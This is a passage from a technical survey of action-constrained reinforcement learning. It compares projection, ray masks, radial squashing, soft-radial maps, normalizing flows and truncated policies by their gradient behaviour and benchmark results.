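| Ray mask | −20.45 ± 16.39 | −0.26 ± 0.05 | −0.63 ± 0.03 | 1,942 ± 993 |
| Generator mask | 18.60 ± 22.02 | −0.25 ± 0.02 | −0.68 ± 0.07 | 1,444 ± 703 |
| Truncated policy | −13.66 ± 19.97 | −0.23 ± 0.02 | −0.66 ± 0.02 | – |

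The masks did much better than the baselines in the Seeker and Walker2D tasks, but on the quadrotors random replacement did about as well. Plain PPO's score on Walker2D is a poor measure of its learning, because every violation of the power limit ended the episode. Without the limit, plain PPO did slightly better than the ray mask. None of the baselines used the closest-point projection, so the experiment does not show whether a one-to-one map works better than that projection.

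The generator mask applies when the safe set is a zonotope. The policy outputs coefficients β, and the executed action is c + Gβ, where c is the zonotope's center and the columns of G are its generators. This map is not one-to-one if there are more generators than action components. But if the generators span the action space, the map loses none of the critic's gradient g with respect to the action, because the policy receives Gᵀg, which is zero only if g is zero.

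Extra generators give the policy more outputs. In Walker2D, the generator mask used 36 generators for six joints and performed worse than the ray mask. In initial experiments with 12 generators, which cover less of the safe set, it performed better than the ray mask.

### Clipping only the unsafe proposals

The α-projection, which Sanket and colleagues introduced in 2020, also moves actions along rays, but it leaves safe actions unchanged and pulls unsafe actions towards the centre only until they reach the boundary. All unsafe actions on the same ray therefore map to the same boundary action, so the map is not one-to-one and the gradient loses its component along the ray.

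To the right of the rectangle, the executed action is (1, u2/u1) as long as |u2| ≤ 2u1. At (3, 0), the Jacobian is

```
[ 0   0  ]
[ 0  1/3 ]
```

and the policy receives (0, 0.67) instead of (−1, 2). The second component of the executed action can still improve, but training ends at (1, 1), as it does with the projection.

The difference appears near corners. The closest-point projection sends (2, 3) to the corner (1, 2) and passes no gradient to the policy. The α-projection sends it to (1, 1.5), where the critic's gradient is (−1, −1), and the policy receives (0.75, −0.5). Clipping along a ray removes only one direction of the gradient, however many constraints the proposal violates.

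Kasaura and colleagues compared the α-projection with radial squashing, a map of their own that uses the same rays but is one-to-one:

u → c + tanh(‖u − c‖ / ‖b − c‖) (b − c),

where b is the point at which the ray through u leaves the safe set. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises almost in proportion to small inputs and levels off just below 1 for large ones. The table gives average rewards and standard errors with TD3. The last three rows use batches of 16.

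| Robot and limit | Closest-point projection in the policy | α-projection | Radial squashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, torque in a disc | 19.12 ± 0.30 | 18.46 ± 0.86 | 18.76 ± 0.37 |
| Reacher, power 3 | 16.48 ± 0.60 | 17.07 ± 0.32 | 16.40 ± 0.50 |
| HalfCheetah, power 20 | 7,053 ± 239 | 7,245 ± 191 | 7,387 ± 204 |
| Hopper, positive power 10 | 3,154 ± 122 | 3,262 ± 31 | 3,221 ± 49 |
| Walker2d, positive power 10 | 2,837 ± 431 | 3,483 ± 117 | 4,013 ± 137 |

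The two radial maps differ mainly in whether they keep the gradient along the ray, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of that gradient. The gap is clear only on Walker2d, where the one-to-one map is ahead. With the tuned batch size, that lead shrinks to 4,341 against 4,071, and the α-projection leads on HalfCheetah with 9,165 against 8,736. Losing the gradient along the ray seems to have hurt performance little in this benchmark.

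Radial squashing keeps every gradient direction, but it can still perform poorly. With soft actor-critic, it scored −2.26 on Reacher under a limit that depends on the joint angle, while projection in the environment scored 18.19. Kasaura and colleagues have no explanation for this failure.

### Small gradients and zero gradients

A one-to-one map can come close to the projection's behaviour, but its gradient then comes close to zero too. The hyperbolic ray mask of Walter and colleagues resembles radial squashing, rescaled so that the edge of the proposal range maps exactly to the boundary. It replaces the linear fraction of the way to the boundary with

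tanh(λ_u / λ_S) / tanh(λ_A / λ_S),

where λ_u is the proposal's distance from the centre. The mask moves the safe action (0.5, 0) only to (0.46, 0), whereas the linear mask moves it to (0.125, 0). In return, it squeezes all unsafe proposals into a thin layer near the boundary.

A slower squeeze is possible. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, first clip a proposal along its ray and then pull the result towards the centre by a factor r that grows with the proposal's squared distance ρ from the centre. One of their choices is

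r(ρ) = ε + (1 − ε) ρ / (ρ + λ), with 0 < ε < 1 and λ > 0.

This soft-radial map sends every proposal, however large, to a point strictly inside the safe set. The next table compares all five maps at the proposal (3, 0), with ε = 0.05 and λ = 1. The last column gives the number of updates until the first component of the executed action falls to 0.6, assuming the second component of the proposal stays at 0 and each step is a quarter of the gradient.

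| Map | Executed action | Gradient received | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest-point projection | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | never |
| α-projection | (1, 0) | (0, 0.67) | never |
| Linear ray mask | (0.75, 0) | (−0.125, 0.5) | 29 |
| Soft-radial map | (0.905, 0) | (−0.046, 0.60) | about 95 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | (0.996, 0) | (−0.010, 0.66) | about 220 |

A small gradient slows training, but training still ends in the right place if nothing disturbs it. In a network, gradients from other states disturb it through the shared parameters. An inward gradient of 0.010 in one state has little influence on those parameters if other states contribute gradients a hundred times as large.

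Rounding can also reduce a small gradient to zero. In single-precision arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 when its input exceeds about 9, so its computed slope is 0. If the limit on u1 were 0.3, the proposal (3, 0) would be ten times as far from the centre as the boundary is, and the hyperbolic mask's computed gradient along the ray would be zero. The soft-radial map's slope falls as the inverse cube of the distance, so it stays useful much further out.

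Walter and colleagues prove that the Jacobian of any ray mask has full rank wherever it exists, except in a tiny ball around the centre that their formula treats separately. They describe an action by its distance from the centre and its angles. The mask does not change the angles, and it scales the distance by a factor that is never zero, so any small change in the proposal changes the executed action. They conclude that the linear mask weakens the gradient only along the ray. This is true when sideways movement is measured by angle, but a given change of angle moves the executed action less when the action is closer to the centre. In ordinary coordinates, the mask therefore shrinks sideways movements too, as the table shows.

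Schneider and Kuhn prove a similar full-rank result for the soft-radial map. Wherever the map has a derivative, the gradient with respect to the proposal therefore vanishes only if the gradient of the objective with respect to the action does. They also prove that the size of the gradient does not, in general, guarantee anything about the remaining loss, because when the proposal is far from the safe set, the gradient can be tiny while the action is still poor. If the best safe action lies on the boundary, the proposal has to grow without limit for the action to approach it.

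### The soft-radial map on decision tasks

Schneider and Kuhn trained networks whose outputs must stay within hard limits. The objective was known during training, so there was no critic. The tasks were to divide a portfolio among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each, and to distribute ride-sharing vehicles over 150 zones. Their clipping baseline was RAYEN, a layer that cuts off unsafe outputs along rays, much as the α-projection does. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its variability.

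| Map | Portfolio, Sharpe ratio | Ride-sharing, demand served | Time per portfolio decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest-point projection | 0.44 ± 0.13 | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 5.81 ms |
| Clipping along rays | 0.60 ± 0.06 | 0.84 ± 0.00 | 0.68 ms |
| Soft-radial map | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.84 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ms |

In the ride-sharing task, clipping did as well as the one-to-one map, even though clipping loses one direction of the gradient. The closest-point projection loses one direction for every zone whose allocation hits a limit, which can be most of the 150 zones. The projection therefore probably did poorly because of how many directions it lost, rather than because it lost any particular one.

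In a controlled test on quadratic problems, Schneider and Kuhn varied how far the best decision lay from the boundary. The projection's relative gap to the optimum was 0.07 at every distance, against about 0.03 for clipping and 0.02 to 0.03 for the soft-radial map. The projection's gap was the same even when the best decision lay exactly on the boundary, where losing an inward direction should do no harm, so that loss may not fully explain the gap. Getting stuck at corners could explain it, but two correction-based layers that do not use the closest-point projection in training had the same gap.

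In another test, all the best decisions lay on one face of the safe set, and the researchers compared the soft-radial map with a clipping map that kept the same distance from the boundary. With a tight limit on the size of the proposals, both had a relative regret of about 0.445. With the loosest limit, the soft-radial map had a regret of 0.065 and clipping had 0.055. So a one-to-one map has no advantage when the best action is on the boundary, and may be slightly worse.

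The soft-radial map changes outputs that are already safe, so it is a poor choice of safety filter for a network that has finished training. When Schneider and Kuhn attached it to such a network, the gap was 0.237, compared with 0.176 for clipping, which leaves safe outputs unchanged. After 30 more epochs of training, the gap was 0.029 with the soft-radial map and 0.036 with clipping.

### Ray masks in differentiable simulators

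Walter and colleagues used the linear ray mask with SHAC, which differentiates through a simulator. On the quadrotor, the return was −251 with the mask and −333 with the projection, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Both were below the −157 of unprotected training. On the pendulum, both maps ended with a return of −8 and took about the same time. On the energy system, the return was −8,793 with the mask and −89,167 with the projection. Weaker gradients may have steadied training there, as they may have with the projection.

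On the energy system, PPO did much worse with the mask than with the projection, with returns of −339,006 and −2,293 respectively. PPO does not use the mask's Jacobian, but the mask still shrinks the effect of every change in the proposed action, so differences between samples are harder to detect.

The next table counts the runs, out of ten, in which SHAC did not converge with different ray masks.

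| Variant | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, with distance penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, with identity gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, with distance penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two pendulum runs got stuck with the projection, too few to establish an advantage for the linear mask. The five runs that got stuck with the identity gradient are stronger evidence. If the choice of gradient made no difference, all five would fall into that group rather than the plain linear group about 3% of the time.

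The identity gradient is the straight-through gradient applied to the mask. On the quadrotor, it closed the gap to unprotected training. Walter and colleagues suspect that runs got stuck in the balancing tasks because of effectively larger steps, and they warn that the gradient can point in the wrong direction when the best action is unsafe.

The rectangle shows how the direction can go wrong. At the proposal (2, 3), the ray leaves the rectangle through its right side but leaves the range of proposals through the top. The Jacobian there is

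```
[  0     0.25 ]
[ −0.56  0.75 ]
```

Raising u1 leaves the first component of the executed action unchanged and lowers the second. If the critic's gradient is (1, 0.2), moving u a small step along it lowers the critic's estimate. This cannot happen with the closest-point projection, because its Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

The hyperbolic mask had a clearly lower return than the projection in the balancing tasks, despite its full-rank Jacobian. With a distance penalty added, it gave the best quadrotor result of all the safeguards, which suggests that the gradient along the ray had been too small to matter. The penalty helped the linear mask less. That mask moves every action except the centre, so the penalty always pulls towards the centre, even when the executed action is already the best one.

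### Finding a centre

Every radial map needs a centre inside the safe set, and the position of that centre affects the gradient. If the centre in the rectangle example were (0.9, 0) instead of (0, 0), the linear mask would squeeze all proposals between 0.9 and 4 into the last 0.1 before the limit. The slope there would be about 0.03, compared with 0.39 on the other side of the centre.

The description of a zonotope or a ball includes its centre. If a limit on the next state determines the safe actions instead, a program has to compute a centre in each state. Kasaura and colleagues use the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the safe set, and store it in the replay buffer so that later updates can reuse it.

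Walter and colleagues compared two approximations. One grows a zonotope inside the safe set and uses its centre. The other projects the proposal to the nearest safe action, continues in a straight line to the far side of the set, and takes the midpoint. The midpoint method corrects only unsafe proposals, so it has the trade-off described at the start of this section. With safe actions between −1 and 1 and proposals up to 4, a proposal of 1 stays at 1, while a proposal of 1.01 jumps to about 0.25.

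SHAC's return on the quadrotor was −432 with the midpoint method and −251 with the zonotope method. On the energy system, it was −79,594 with the midpoint method and −8,793 with the zonotope method. Walter and colleagues conclude that a smooth map matters more for learning than rare corrections.

The zonotope method slows training. On the pendulum, the ray mask multiplied SHAC's training time by 9.9, while the projection multiplied it by 5.1. With fixed limits, mapping along a ray is faster than projecting, because a ray's exit point from a polytope has a simple formula, whereas finding the closest point generally requires a solver. This is why the radial maps were so much faster in the portfolio task.

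### Learned one-to-one maps

One can also learn the map instead of fixing it in advance. A normalizing flow is a neural network made of invertible layers, so different inputs always give different outputs. FlowPG (2023), by Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, passes the policy's output through such a flow to keep the gradient from vanishing. The same researchers published a successor in 2025.

A flow does not need a centre or a convex safe set. Although a learned flow is invertible, its outputs may miss part of the safe set or fall outside it. Any output that falls outside must be corrected, and if this is done by closest-point projection, the zero-gradient effect returns for that output. A continuous flow also cannot cover two separate safe regions exactly, because it maps a connected set of inputs to a connected set of outputs.

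Schneider and Kuhn describe a related method, homeomorphic projection, that trains an invertible network to deform the safe set into a ball. To correct an unsafe output, the program maps it into the ball's coordinates and searches along the line to the centre, checking safety at each step. The final action is safe, but every check requires another pass through the network.

### Policies that sample only safe actions

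A stochastic policy can avoid the map altogether. A truncated policy takes the usual bell curve, cuts off everything outside the safe set and rescales the rest:

π_S(u | x) = π(u | x) / Z for safe actions u, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the probability that the original bell curve assigns to the safe set. In the rectangle example, u1 again has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 before truncation. The truncated policy draws values just inside the limit, with an average of 0.89. Different samples lead to different actions. The average gradient for the mean is −0.027, more than a thousand times the value for projected samples.

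The log-probability gradient now has two terms:

∇θ log π_S = ∇θ log π − ∇θ log Z.

For the mean in this example, the first term is (u1 − 3)/0.25, which is negative for every safe action. The second term changes the sum to (u1 − 0.89)/0.25, so samples on either side of the average move the mean in opposite directions. Without the second term, any sample with a good score moves the mean inward and any sample with a bad score moves it outward, wherever the sample lies.

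Stolz and colleagues left out the second term in their 2024 experiments because Z has no simple formula for a general safe set. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2026), Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff estimate Z using boxes, for which a formula exists. They compute the largest box inside the safe set and the smallest box around it. The true Z lies between the values for these two boxes.

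PPO and soft actor-critic were each trained ten times on two Seeker tasks and a quadrotor. In the Seeker tasks, policies that ignored Z did not learn, while those that used the outer box had the highest or nearly the highest returns. On the quadrotor, policies that ignored Z did not learn when the safe set was a box. When the safe set was a polytope, PPO did slightly better without the estimates.

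The outer box gave the best returns on the Seeker tasks, although its estimates of Z were usually the least accurate. The researchers' explanation is that slightly overestimating Z reduces the numerical problems that occur when Z is very small. The comparison shows the value of estimating Z, but it did not include the closest-point projection, so it does not show whether truncation helps.

#### The cost of drawing a safe sample

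The easiest way to sample from a truncated policy is to draw from the bell curve until a safe action appears. With a mean of 3 in the rectangle, this takes about 30,000 draws on average. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) use this acceptance-rejection method and add an objective that favours trajectories with large safe action sets, where rejections should be rarer. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff object that the method cannot guarantee an action within a fixed time, a guarantee that a controller on a real machine needs.

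A random walk inside the safe set avoids endless rejections, but each sample takes many steps. Stolz and colleagues used one in 2024, and it made the truncated policy about 170 times slower than plain PPO in Walker2D, so they did not train that policy on the task. The ray mask was 2.7 times slower than plain PPO, and the generator mask was 1.6 times slower.

The 2026 method tries rejection first and switches to the random walk if it finds no safe action within a set number of attempts, 100 in the timing tests. Switching removed the very long waits that occurred with rejection alone. The researchers also rewrote the random walk so that a gradient can pass through the sample, which soft actor-critic requires.

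To test a trained policy without randomness, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff execute the most probable safe action. For a Gaussian with independent components, this is the closest-point projection of the mean onto the safe set, with distance along each component measured in that component's standard deviations. If the mean is outside the safe set, the executed action is therefore on the boundary, even though training never differentiates through this projection.
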